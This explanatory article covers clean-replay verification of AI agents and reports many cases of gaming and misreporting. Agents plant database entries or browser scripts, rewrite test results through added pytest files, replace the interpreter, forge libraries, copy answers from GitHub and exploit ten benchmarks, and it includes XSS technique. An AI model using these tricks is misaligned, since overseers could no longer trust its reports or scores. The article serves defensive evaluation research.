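# Checking an AI agent's claims by replaying its proof of concept in a fresh environment

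## How an agent can spoil its own test, and what a fresh replay changes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use websites over many steps, using each result to choose the next action. Researchers and companies give agents tasks with a definite result, such as a repaired program, a mathematical proof, or a demonstration of a security hole in software. A long run contains more actions than anyone wants to read, so a second program usually checks whether the agent succeeded. This program and the procedure around it make up the verifier. Its verdict may be used in a published score, in training the next model, or in a bug report to the software's maintainers.

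Reward hacking is obtaining the success verdict without doing the task as intended. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the task's instructions. Agents often have the opportunity because the command line they need for honest work also gives them access to the files, databases and test programs that the verdict depends on. Clean replay takes away this opportunity. The operator discards everything the agent did while searching except a defined submission, such as a script or a proof, and runs that submission on a fresh copy of the system that the agent never touched.

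Containers make such copies easy to create. A container is a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and running programs, which an operator can start quickly and delete without disturbing anything outside it. A snapshot is a saved state of a container, from which the operator can start any number of identical copies. Some snapshots hold only files, while others, such as those in *SWE-Residual* (2026), also hold the running programs, frozen mid-task. *SWE-Residual* tests how coding agents cope with a machine on which an earlier agent has already worked. For a clean replay, it matters most that someone saves the snapshot before the agent acts.

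### A flaw that exists only in the database

Suppose an agent has to find a cross-site scripting flaw in a note-taking website. With this kind of flaw, one user can get script code into a page, and the code runs in the browser of another user who opens the page. The site's save form strips script code from every note. The page that displays notes doesn't clean them again, because notes normally reach the database only through the form.

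The agent works on its own copy of the site, with the source code, a command line and access to the database. It submits a dozen harmful notes through the form, and the form strips each one. The agent then writes a harmful note straight into the database. The checker opens the page in a real browser, detects that script runs, and reports success.

The report is correct that script ran. But an outsider could not have put that script in the database, and a person who can already write to the database has little need for a flaw in the form. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that did this while looking for cross-site scripting flaws in real web applications. It changed the database with commands on the server and then received the success verdict.

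An agent can spoil its own test this way without planning to cheat. It might plant the note to learn how the page displays script, move on to other work, and much later mistake the running script for a discovery. The checker can't distinguish this mistake from deliberate cheating.

### Two ways to reach a verdict

Call the state of the agent's machine at the start s_0, and its state after the agent's last action s_T. Let V be the verifier, which takes a state and returns pass or fail. The usual verdict is then

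V(s_T).

Judging the final state means the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's word. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines the outcome of an attempt as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it has made a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This definition doesn't limit the agent's access to the database. *Terminal-World* (2026), a project that generates command-line tasks for agents in bulk, tells the model that writes its verifiers that the check will run in the same sandbox after the agent has finished, and that the verifier should not assume a restart.

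s_T mixes the agent's honest work with leftovers and planted evidence. On the note site, it contains the harmful note. If the checker's own program, V, is stored on that machine, it is part of s_T too, so the agent can alter V as well as the evidence.

Clean replay gives a different verdict:

V(R(s_0, a, r)).

Here a is the submission, and r is whatever the replay draws anew each time. R restores the clean snapshot s_0, runs a against it, and returns the resulting state along with anything it recorded during the run. The expression does not include s_T, the state the agent left behind.

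On the note site, *a* might be a script of web requests plus the address of the page the victim should open. R starts a copy of the site whose database holds no planted note. The script submits its harmful note through the form, which strips the code, so nothing runs when the victim's browser opens the page, and the verdict is fail. If the agent had discovered that the form doesn't clean note titles, its script would have put the code in a title, and the verdict would have been pass.

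The fresh randomness also makes proof of success harder to fake. Suppose the planted code has to report a number to the checker to prove that it ran. If the number never changes, an agent can learn it during exploration and look for another way to deliver it. Lyu and colleagues draw a new single-use token for each attempt and give it to the attack script during the replay, so a recording of an earlier success carries the wrong token. The randomness r also includes chance differences in timing, since no two runs of a web server match in every detail.

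Now take two explorations, one a patient reading of the source code, the other an afternoon of database edits and deleted logs. If both end in the same a, both face the same test. For any given r the replay does the same thing and returns the same verdict. And since r does not depend on what happened during exploration, both have the same chance of passing:

P(pass | a, exploration) = P(pass | a).

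Zeng and colleagues point out that once grading happens in a separate environment, an agent can attack the verdict only through the outputs that reach the verifier or through the way the verifier checks them.

Replaying the proof of concept in a fresh environment lets the operator give the agent source code, administrator passwords and a command line while it explores, because the state it creates with them is not carried into the replay. RECEIPT, a verifier for web flaws built by Lyu and colleagues, works this way. The operator can also tell the agent why a submission failed and let it try again, since the next attempt still has to go through a new replay. However, repeated attempts make it more likely that a worthless submission will pass by accident. If the chance is 1% per try, at least one of a hundred independent tries will pass about 63% of the time.

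### What has to hold, and what still does not follow

The property depends on s_0 and V staying fixed and on nothing but a passing from the agent's environment into the fresh one. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary ways.

An agent that can write to the stored snapshot can plant its note there, and every "fresh" copy will contain it. Protecting the verifier means protecting the place where the score is stored as well as the test program. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a test runner that read its reward from a file the agent could plant. It is also easy to overlook a second channel between the original and clean copies. If both copies of the note site use the same database server, the planted note is already there when the clean copy starts. A script that fetches instructions from an outside server the agent controls also undermines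 the replay, because what the script does no longer depends only on what the agent submitted. The trusted components are the parts that must work correctly and stay out of the agent's reach, including the underlying computer and the software that keeps the containers apart.

Even if all of that holds, a pass does not show that a is a genuine solution. The agent on the note site may have read the administrator's password during exploration and written it into its proof-of-concept script. Many sites deliberately let administrators insert script. The replay then logs in as the administrator and adds script by a permitted route, and that script runs in the victim's browser. The verdict is wrong even though only a was carried into the fresh environment, because V checked whether script ran, not whether an ordinary user could make it run.

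A similar problem arises if the rules allow a proof of concept to contain database commands, because the replay will then write the harmful note into the clean database exactly as the agent did the first time. The rules on what a proof of concept may contain are therefore part of the test. For tasks that produce a set of files, Zeng and colleagues use the term "output specification" for the list of what may be carried into the fresh environment. They warn that a broad list can let in tampered inputs or executable code along with the legitimate work.

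A submission can also attack the checker after it arrives. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), separates flaws that need a shared environment from a flaw that an agent can exploit by sending hostile code to a remote test server. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports a recurring version of this attack from a study of cheating agents. The verifier loads the agent's file in a format that can execute code, and the submission runs commands during its own evaluation. The verdict still depends only on s_0, a and r, but that property is no longer worth much.

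### Tampering and answer retrieval

Clean replay defends against tampering, which means changing the state or the checker to get a passing verdict. Answer retrieval is a different kind of cheating, where the agent finds an existing solution or the expected results and submits them.

*EvilGenie* (2025) gives the agent a folder containing a programming problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, all of which the agent can open and edit. The agent can tamper with the test by rewriting the script, or retrieve the answers by submitting a "solution" that looks up the expected outputs in the test file. Running the submission with an untouched script would undo the tampering, but the lookup would still work wherever the test file is present. The benchmark therefore withholds a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and doesn't tell the agent they exist.

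In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) separately tested two ways an agent can cheat when asked to improve a machine-learning model, which are tampering with the evaluation and reading held-out test data. For each of two language models, they ran scripted attacks in 120 episodes under each of four sets of rules. With no protection, both attacks succeeded in every episode. Scoring with an untouched outside copy of the evaluation code stopped all the tampering but left the reading at 100%. Blocking access to the held-out data stopped the reading but left tampering at 100%. Only the two defences together stopped both. Because Atinafu and Cohen wrote the attacks to exploit these specific weaknesses, the figures don't measure how often real agents cheat.

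In some audits, retrieving answers is more common than manipulating the grader. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source language models, includes an audit of its agents on command-line tasks. The audit found eight cases in which agents read expected answers stored in plain text in a task's setup files, four in which they downloaded the benchmark's own solutions, and two in which they manipulated the grader. In one of the download cases, the agent had accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token for GitHub, a site that hosts program code, located the task in the benchmark's public repository, and downloaded the solution.

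Such a submission passes when replayed on a clean machine, and in a sense it should, because the solution works. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs that earned the full reward on the same task, matching customer records for a telecom company. The verifier was already isolated from the agent in both. In one run, the agent built a matching procedure from the records it had. In the other, it downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and rearranged them into the required format.

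The remedies for retrieval limit what the agent can read while it explores. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns task writers that the agent can generally read any file they build into its container, and recommends putting test material in a folder that is added only just before the tests run. Network access is harder to close off. The *Avalon-M1* team scrubbed the solutions from its repositories' history, but in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit, the agent still fetched the repository or the relevant code change from GitHub. The team then restricted which hosts and addresses each container could contact.

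Looking up a published attack can spoil a result, depending on what the result is for. If the agent on the note site submits a published attack on the site's version and it passes, the site is vulnerable and its maintainers should fix it. But the pass is false if the run was meant to measure how well the agent finds flaws, because the agent didn't find this one itself.

### A reset between attempts is not a separate verifier

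Anthropic advises starting each attempt from a clean environment because, in its own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. A reset removes that history before the next attempt. Within a single attempt, however, the agent and the checker still share a machine and the verdict is still V(s_T), so resetting the note site beforehand does not stop the agent from planting its note during the attempt.

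Every episode that Atinafu and Cohen ran began in a fresh workspace, but scripted tampering still succeeded every time the agent could edit the evaluation code. Zheng and colleagues examined 419 episodes of cheating on 178 tasks to determine which safeguards, each used alone, would have blocked the agent's route. A separate environment for the verifier would have closed the routes in 82–95% of the tasks exposed to each of four kinds of cheating, which were reading protected material, changing trusted state, adding undeclared files to the evaluation, and supplying the score from an untrusted source. A fresh environment for each attempt would have closed none. These figures come from records of past runs, so they cannot show what the same agents would have tried next.

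Part of that gain comes from limiting what the agent can retrieve. Moving the verifier elsewhere takes its test files out of the agent's container, and hiding those files accounts for most of the improvement on protected material. The move does not affect answers on the public internet.

Harbor (2026), a framework for running agents in containers, added an option in May 2026 to check a task in a separate sandbox. The task's author lists the files to copy into that sandbox, and running programs are not transferred. If the submission is a plain data file, "replay" may mean only copying the file and inspecting it in the new sandbox.

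A replay that repeats everything an agent did would also repeat any tampering. *SWE-Residual* replays an earlier agent's whole sequence of commands in a fresh environment, which suits its purpose of rebuilding the machine with the mess that agent left. Clean replay instead works by leaving out almost everything the agent did.

### Counting the errors

A verifier can err by passing a submission that is not a real success (a false acceptance) or by refusing one that is (a false rejection). Suppose the agent on the note site submits 100 claimed flaws, all different, and 20 of them are real. A replay verifier might sort them like this (the numbers are invented):

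| | Real flaw | No real flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 18 | 6 (false acceptances) | 24 |
| Verifier refuses | 2 (false rejections) | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted submissions that are real, here 18 out of 24, or 75%. Recall is the share of real submissions that the verifier accepts, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. If the verifier checked the agent's own machine instead of a fresh environment and accepted 30 planted notes in addition to those 24 submissions, precision would drop to 18 out of 54, or 33%, and recall would not change.

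Precision also depends on the share of the agent's claims that are real. If only 2 of the 100 claims were real, the same verifier, with the same error rates, would accept about 1.8 real flaws and 7.4 false ones on average, for a precision of roughly 20%. Precision therefore falls when an agent cheats more often, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

Some errors in a task's tests can be found before any agent attempts it. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the similarly named *Terminal-World*, puts each task through two trial runs. A reference solution has to pass every test, which guards against false rejections, and a run that does nothing has to fail every test, which guards against false acceptances. Neither run checks whether the tests resist cheating. A useful measure of that is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate cheating attempts that earn the reward.

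Recall, as defined here, covers only the flaws that the agent submitted. If the note site had 30 real flaws and the agent demonstrated 20 of them, the 18 that the verifier confirmed are 60% of the total. That share is the combined detection power of the agent and verifier, and it can be low even if the verifier is strict enough to reach perfect precision.

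## What happened when agents and checkers shared a machine

Several benchmarks that AI companies use to compare models have run their checks on a machine the agent controlled. In May 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, an audit of ten popular benchmarks. The team built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten, and on nine of them the exploit earned credit for nearly every task.

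BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code and maps the places where the agent's output enters the evaluator. It then checks that map against eight flaw patterns, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools, and lists each flaw with its severity and the tasks it affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and revises it to cover more tasks. BenchJack can read the whole benchmark in advance, but the exploit may rely only on what a model could see and do during the test.

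The team drew the eight patterns from earlier reports of cheating. The last column below follows from what clean replay carries over and what it leaves behind, and is not part of the Berkeley work.

| Flaw pattern | What goes wrong | Does clean replay remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and evaluator share files or processes | Yes, for anything outside the submission |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | No |
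| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs text or files that the agent supplies | No |
| Instructions to an AI judge | The agent's answer goes into the judging model's prompt and can contain orders | No |
| Weak text matching | A long answer that lists many likely values counts as a match | No |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some path skips the real check, for example after a crash | No |
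| Trust in untrusted output | The evaluator believes a log or score file that the agent could have written | Only if the agent wrote it during exploration |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, such as administrator rights | Partly, since changes to the old machine no longer count |

BenchJack listed 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly few, but they tended to make every task in a benchmark exploitable. The team labeled isolation failure, trust in untrusted output, or both as the main route into six of the ten benchmarks. The exploits are firmer evidence than the flaw count, because the team ran them and recorded the scores, whereas the count depends on how the tool separates one flaw from another.

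The team also tried repairing the benchmarks. A second coding agent patched each one against the exploit, and BenchJack then attacked the patched version. Almost all the old exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench (mixed tasks), WebArena (web browsing), OSWorld (desktop use) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repair). After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of the four were still hackable. On WebArena and OSWorld the share reached zero, meaning that BenchJack could find no further exploits. Claude Code powered both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might have found more.

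Two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly exploitable after patching. The Berkeley team blames their design, in which the agent and the evaluator run in the same environment, so a check added to the evaluator's code is one more thing for the agent to bypass. This explanation fits SWE-Bench Pro less well, because the audit lists isolation failure among that benchmark's main flaws too, yet patching still worked there.

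### How a patch could control its own grade

SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from a public software project, and the agent must write a patch, a file of changes to the project's code. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the project's tests in the same container. Before running the tests, it restores the test files that the official fix changed, but it leaves any other files that the patch added.

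Python's usual testing program automatically loads certain support files that it finds in a project, and those files can contain code. If an agent's patch adds such a file, its code runs in the same process as the tests. The evaluator relies on the results that process reports, so the added code can change each result before the evaluator reads it. The Berkeley team made the tests pass across the benchmark with nine lines of such code.

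A fresh container alone would not stop this attack, because the extra file is part of the patch. The operator also has to restrict which files a patch may add, or remove the support files before testing.

Other attacks leave nothing in the patch, and a fresh container does stop those. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, originally ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted agent that received full marks without editing any source code. It replaced the Python interpreter with a stand-in that reported success. The paper's figures come from researchers at Scale AI, which developed the benchmark, and Reflection AI.

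Dan and colleagues' revised procedure saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the task's container, and runs the tests there. It also cuts off the internet while the agent works. Some agents that couldn't download a software library made a fake one. Google's Gemini did so in three tasks by forging library records or editing the store of downloaded libraries, and two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, forged a library version. All of these solutions passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the clean container, because the forged files were not in the patch. A solution would have passed there too if the agent had put its fake library in the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches for fake libraries.

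Leftovers can also hurt honest agents. In a side experiment, Dan and colleagues graded runs in the containers the agents had used. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with a different version of Node than the grader used, and the grader then crashed, so the runs counted as failures. In other cases, an agent had set its changes aside and brought them back, which left old compiled files on the machine, so the verifier tested the original code instead of the repaired code. Sharing a machine caused these false rejections, and discarding the leftovers would avoid them.

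### Two counts of hackable terminal tasks

Terminal-Bench and similar benchmarks give an agent a command line and a job such as configuring a server, and each task comes with its own tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) reported that 323 of 1,968 such tasks were hackable. In October, Zeng and colleagues reported 409 of 1,860. The details suggest that the problem did not get worse between the two reports, despite the higher count.

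| | Zhong and colleagues, June | Zeng and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hackable tasks | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| Of these, from SETA | 238 | 238 |
| Of these, from the Terminal-Bench family | 85 | 171 |
| Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Attack runs that passed the verifier | 4,848 | 4,848 |
| Passing runs judged to be hacks | 3,632 | 3,632 |

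Both audits used the same five benchmarks and three attacking models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), and their run counts are identical. They almost certainly describe one collection of runs, which Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had released in April in *Terminal Wrench* with yet another count of hackable tasks, 331.

The two totals for tasks examined differ because some tasks appear in more than one benchmark. The figure of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice, and 1,860 counts each task once. The 323 hackable tasks were already free of duplicates, so the matching June rate is 323 out of 1,860, or about 17%. The rest of the gap lies entirely in the Terminal-Bench family, where the number of hackable tasks doubled with no additional hack runs. SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, has the same count in both audits. A change in how the researchers assigned or counted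 tasks, rather than a change in the agents, would explain this. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the choice of count moves the hackable share from 15% to 53%. Version 2.1 has since revised 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

To obtain the hacks, the researchers added an instruction to each task that told the agent to find a shortcut past the tests instead of doing the job. The agents could not see the verifier's code. In the first stage, they made more than 40,000 attempts, about 21 per task, and produced at least one apparent hack on 395 tasks. A second round of attacks on those 395 tasks produced the 4,848 passing runs.

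A language model judged 75% of the passing runs to be hacks rather than honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments in which it had reported a hack and found no mistakes. If those 49 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The check covered only runs that the model had called hacks, so it doesn't show how many hacks the model missed.

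In one SETA task, the agent has to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The tests use a system tool to check which resolutions are available. Some agents replaced the tool with a script that printed the expected answer, others installed empty packages under the required names, and others started a dummy process that looked like the display. A test that blocked any one of these tricks would still allow the other two.

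These tricks rely on changes to the machine, but the most common kind of hack in the collection does not. Bercovich and colleagues classed 2,243 of the 3,632 hack runs as "hollow implementation," meaning that the submitted work passes the tests but contains no real logic. Only 428 runs replaced system programs or standard libraries, and 322 tampered with shared data that the tests used. A run can belong to several categories. A hollow program can pass on a clean machine just as it did on the old one, because the tests check too little. Clean replay and better tests therefore address different kinds of hack, although separating the verifier did sharply reduce the success of known attacks when Zeng and colleagues tried it.

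### Cheating on request and cheating unprompted

The chance that an agent cheats successfully in an ordinary run is the product of two numbers:

P(successful cheating) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

A prompt that asks an agent to cheat pushes the probability that it tries towards 1, so the result mostly measures how often an attempt succeeds. This shows how weak the verifier is, but not how often an agent would attack it unprompted. The count of hackable tasks is even less like an ordinary cheating rate, because a task counts if any confirmed attack succeeds, and the count can only grow as researchers make more attempts.

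Models also differ in how far they follow a prompt that tells them to hack. In the second stage of the terminal audit, Claude Opus 4.6 passed by hacking 1,119 times and by solving the task honestly 1,027 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 1,495 times and solved the task honestly 38 times. A difference between the two hack counts would reflect obedience as much as any natural tendency to cheat.

To study unprompted behaviour, Atinafu and Cohen ran agents whose only instruction was to improve a machine-learning model's score. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including the script that computed the score.

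Atinafu and Cohen varied the same two protections as in their scripted attacks, the outside copy of the evaluation code and the block on held-out data, each of which closes only one route. To detect cheating in the unprompted runs, they compared the evaluation script with the original, logged which files the training program opened, and compared the reported score with a trusted one. They didn't treat a score mismatch alone as proof of cheating. In control runs without protections, where the agent changed nothing, the scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes for one language model and 4 of 120 for the other. The detectors correctly flagged none of these as cheating.

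The agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of the unprompted episodes. Half of all episodes ended with a compromised result wherever the agents could edit the evaluation code that produced the score, and none did when the score came from the outside copy. The detectors recorded no attempts to read the held-out data, but the file log can miss reads by a separate program that the training code starts.

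This 50% rate may not hold for other agents. The language models were TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small and far weaker than current leading models. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an "attempt", whatever the reason for it. The runs were split equally between two versions of the agent, so the 50% could mean that one version always edited the script and the other never did.

Other unprompted rates vary widely. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. Gemini forged a library in three of the 642 tasks it attempted on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, or about 0.5%. The rate depends on the model, the task and how easily the agent can reach the evaluator.

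Scoring with the outside copy increased the median runtime by roughly 25–31% in the unprompted runs, while the full set of protections added only about 2% in the control runs. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the agents' behaviour, since agents that keep editing trigger more evaluations, and each one brings additional trusted checks. An operator who needs one verdict at the end of a run should therefore see a smaller slowdown than one who gives the agent a trusted score after every change. These figures cover a protected copy of the evaluation code, and starting a whole fresh environment may add more computing time.

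### A copied answer replays perfectly

Replaying an agent's work in a clean environment doesn't stop the agent from looking up the answer. An agent with internet access can often find the answers to SWE-Bench Pro because people have already fixed its bugs in public projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues shortcuts in coding runs and separates tampering with the test system from three forms of retrieval: fetching the finished patch, searching the web for information about the fix, and looking through the project's stored history.

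Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still fixed the bug in 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114, about a third. Counting every copied solution as a false success would therefore exaggerate how much copying had raised the score.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, also blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. Dan and colleagues report that with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 failures became passes. Chance differences between runs would change results in both directions, so an imbalance this large suggests that retrieval was the main cause.

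Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, reported a similar drop. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared ordinary runs with runs in a stricter setup. The stricter setup removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked the internet except for approved sources of software packages. These are the vendor's own results on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Ordinary setup | History and internet restricted | Drop in points |
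|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor had an AI auditor read the ordinary Opus 4.8 runs, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. If all of those runs had failed without the fix, the score would have dropped to about 32%. It actually dropped to 73.0%, so either the model could solve most of those tasks anyway or the auditor labelled too many runs as retrieval. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt and that agents cheated more when told to keep working without stopping.

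An agent can also find answers in the project history, even with the internet off, because a code repository can contain later versions of the software, including the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that explicit instructions about Git, the tool that stores this history, raised the SWE-Bench Pro scores of all four Qwen models tested. Removing the later history gives a better estimate of the models' ability to repair code, without changing the files the agent has to work on.

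The verifier's replies can also leak answers. *Avalon-M1* reports 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback, tool results or error messages. In one set of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests. An operator who lets an agent retry after a failed replay needs to check these messages too, because they are sent back to the exploration environment. *Avalon-M1* limited its replies to correctness, scores and counts.

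Dan and colleagues allow their agents to contact only the server that runs the model. When the network was open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project they were supposed to repair. With the restriction in place, the system refused a request that Gemini had disguised as traffic to the model's server, and Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the revised tasks. Some of those solutions may come from memory, since the public fixes are older than the models, and closing the network or using a clean container can't remove what a model learned in training.

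## A web-security verifier that replays attacks from a clean copy

RECEIPT, which Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in July 2026, replays an agent's cross-site scripting (XSS) attack on a fresh copy of the website and limits what the attacker and the victim can do there. The limits are needed because the agent plays both roles, and it could make almost any website look vulnerable by giving either one powers that the real person wouldn't have. These two roles make an XSS attack harder to judge than a code repair, which an operator can check by copying the patch into a clean container and running the project's tests.

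### How a stranger's script gets into a page

A web page is a file that mixes text with instructions, including programs in the JavaScript language that the browser runs as it displays the page. Special characters, such as angle brackets, mark where the instructions begin and end. If a site puts a user's words into a page without converting those characters into harmless equivalents, the browser may run part of what the user typed. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for cross-site scripting (XSS) in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the flaw as a failure to neutralize user-controlled input before placing it in a page that other people will see.

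The attack is powerful because it defeats the purpose of the same-origin policy, the rule browsers use to keep websites apart. An origin is the combination of a site's protocol, host name and port number. A script from one origin normally can't read data the browser holds for another, so a script on an attacker's own site can't read the victim's email in another tab. But if the attacker gets the script into a page of the email site, the browser treats it as part of that site. CS 161's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, a textbook chapter for a Berkeley security course, explains that the script can then do anything on the site that the victim can do, and can send the victim's secrets to the attacker. If the victim is an administrator, the attacker gains an administrator's powers.

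In stored XSS, the site saves the attacker's code, for example in a social media post, and sends it to everyone who views the post. In reflected XSS, the code is usually part of a link. For example, a search page that repeats the user's search term may also repeat code that an attacker has put in its place, so the attacker only has to get the victim to open the link. In DOM-based XSS, a script already on the page inserts the attacker's text into the page within the browser.

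XSS ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which drew on 39,080 vulnerability records. It also ranked first the year before. The flaw is so common partly because good filters are hard to write. CS 161 gives the example of a filter that deletes every script tag it finds. An attacker can split one tag around another, so that when the filter deletes the inner tag, the outer pieces join into a working one.

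The attacker's code may appear in a page without running. The site may have converted the code's special characters, so the browser displays it as ordinary text, or it may have a content security policy that tells the browser to run scripts only from approved sources. In a preliminary study, Lyu and colleagues found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, often overlooked this when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent downloaded a page with a command-line tool that doesn't run scripts, saw its own code in the response, and reported a vulnerability. A verifier therefore has to open the page in a real browser and detect whether the code runs.

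### Three ways to pass a browser check without a flaw

A browser check works well for older scanners that test a website only from the outside. The agent in Lyu and colleagues' study had "white-box" access, meaning it could read the site's source code and run commands on its server. The agent used this access to pass the check in three ways without finding a real flaw.

An agent can contaminate the application. It can write a harmful note straight into the database, plant code in uploaded files or session data, or send code through an internal interface that outsiders can't reach. It can also change the application's source code and then claim to have found the flaw it added.

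It also injected script directly into the checker's browser. Agents often write small programs to control a browser during testing, and these programs can run code in an open tab. The checker then detects a running script, even though the website did not deliver it.

Finally, the agent used roles that a real attacker would not have. An administrator's role is one example, since some sites let administrators add their own HTML (the language of web pages), including scripts. Lyu and colleagues also exclude self-XSS, in which the script runs only in the attacker's own browser.

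Restoring a clean copy of the site removes the contamination but doesn't stop the other two behaviours, because a submission can repeat them there. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a verifier must observe real execution, keep the agent from fabricating the signal, and make sure a realistic attacker could carry out the attack.

PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, has noticed similar behaviour. It warned in August that an agent asked to prove a flaw may quietly change the target's configuration or use information an attacker shouldn't have. The warning is based on a practitioner's experience, not a measurement. PentesterLab advises operators to enforce the attacker's starting position instead of only describing it in the prompt, and to reproduce every successful attack from that position, which is close to RECEIPT's design.

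### What the agent explores and what it submits

Before a run, the operator gives RECEIPT the website's setup scripts and a threat model that specifies the attacker and the victim. The attacker may be an anonymous visitor or an ordinary user, and the victim may be an administrator. Lyu and colleagues base these roles on the project's security documentation where it exists, and fix them before the agent starts.

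RECEIPT runs two copies of the website in separate containers. In the first, the exploration environment, the agent has its white-box access and can log in to any of the prepared accounts. Its changes remain in place while it searches, although it can ask for a reset. The agent has no such access to the second copy, where RECEIPT judges its submissions. Lyu and colleagues call this separation "environment isolation".

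One flaw the agent found this way was in Docmost, an open-source program for team wikis. Docmost lets users attach SVG images, which can contain scripts, to pages. It also has a public address for profile pictures and logos, and files requested through it open directly in the browser. The developers meant this address to serve only safe formats such as JPG and PNG, but the code checked the form of the file's name and ignored the folders before it. An attacker could therefore write an address that led out of the picture folder and into the one that held an attached SVG. If a victim opened that address, their browser would run the attacker's script.

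To find this flaw, the agent had to connect attachments and profile pictures, two features that are mostly unrelated in normal use. It could read the code for both, while a scanner without access to the code would have had to discover the combination by trying requests.

The agent then writes a proof of concept in three parts, and this is all that passes to the verification environment:

| Part of the submission | What it does | In the Docmost case |
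|---|---|---|
| Attacker script | Acts as the attacker over the web | Logs in, creates content, uploads a harmless file to learn where Docmost stores attachments, then uploads the SVG and builds the address |
| Victim address | Specifies the page that the victim opens | Leads from the public picture service to the uploaded SVG |
| Victim actions | List what the victim does on the page | None, because the script runs when the SVG opens |

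### Replaying the Docmost attack

The replay has five steps.

1. RECEIPT takes a fresh copy of Docmost from a pool of copies that it started in advance. This copy has the accounts needed for the test but none of the agent's earlier changes.
2. RECEIPT prepares the victim's browser by adding a function that records every call made to it. Lyu and colleagues call this function a sentinel. RECEIPT also draws a random token for this attempt.
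3. The attacker script receives the token and runs in a third container, from which it can reach the fresh copy only over the network. It logs in as an ordinary user and uploads an SVG whose code will call the sentinel with the token.
4. The victim's browser, which shares no login or other data with the attacker, opens the submitted address. RECEIPT would now carry out the victim actions, but this submission has none.
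5. RECEIPT accepts the submission if a script in the victim's page has called the sentinel with the right token. Otherwise, it rejects the submission and returns structured feedback, and the agent can continue exploring.

The agent's instructions are to write code that calls the sentinel. Because each attempt uses a new token, a correct call shows that information given to the attacker script during this replay reached code running in the victim's browser. Lyu and colleagues call this safeguard "verdict binding."

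The acceptance rule can be stated with the earlier notation, where *s_0* is the clean snapshot and *R* is the replay. The submission *a* now has three parts, namely the attacker script *p*, the victim address *u* and the list of victim actions *m*. Let *θ* be the threat model and *t* the token. Then

accept (p, u, m) if and only if sentinel(t) runs in the victim's browser during R(s_0, θ, (p, u, m), t).

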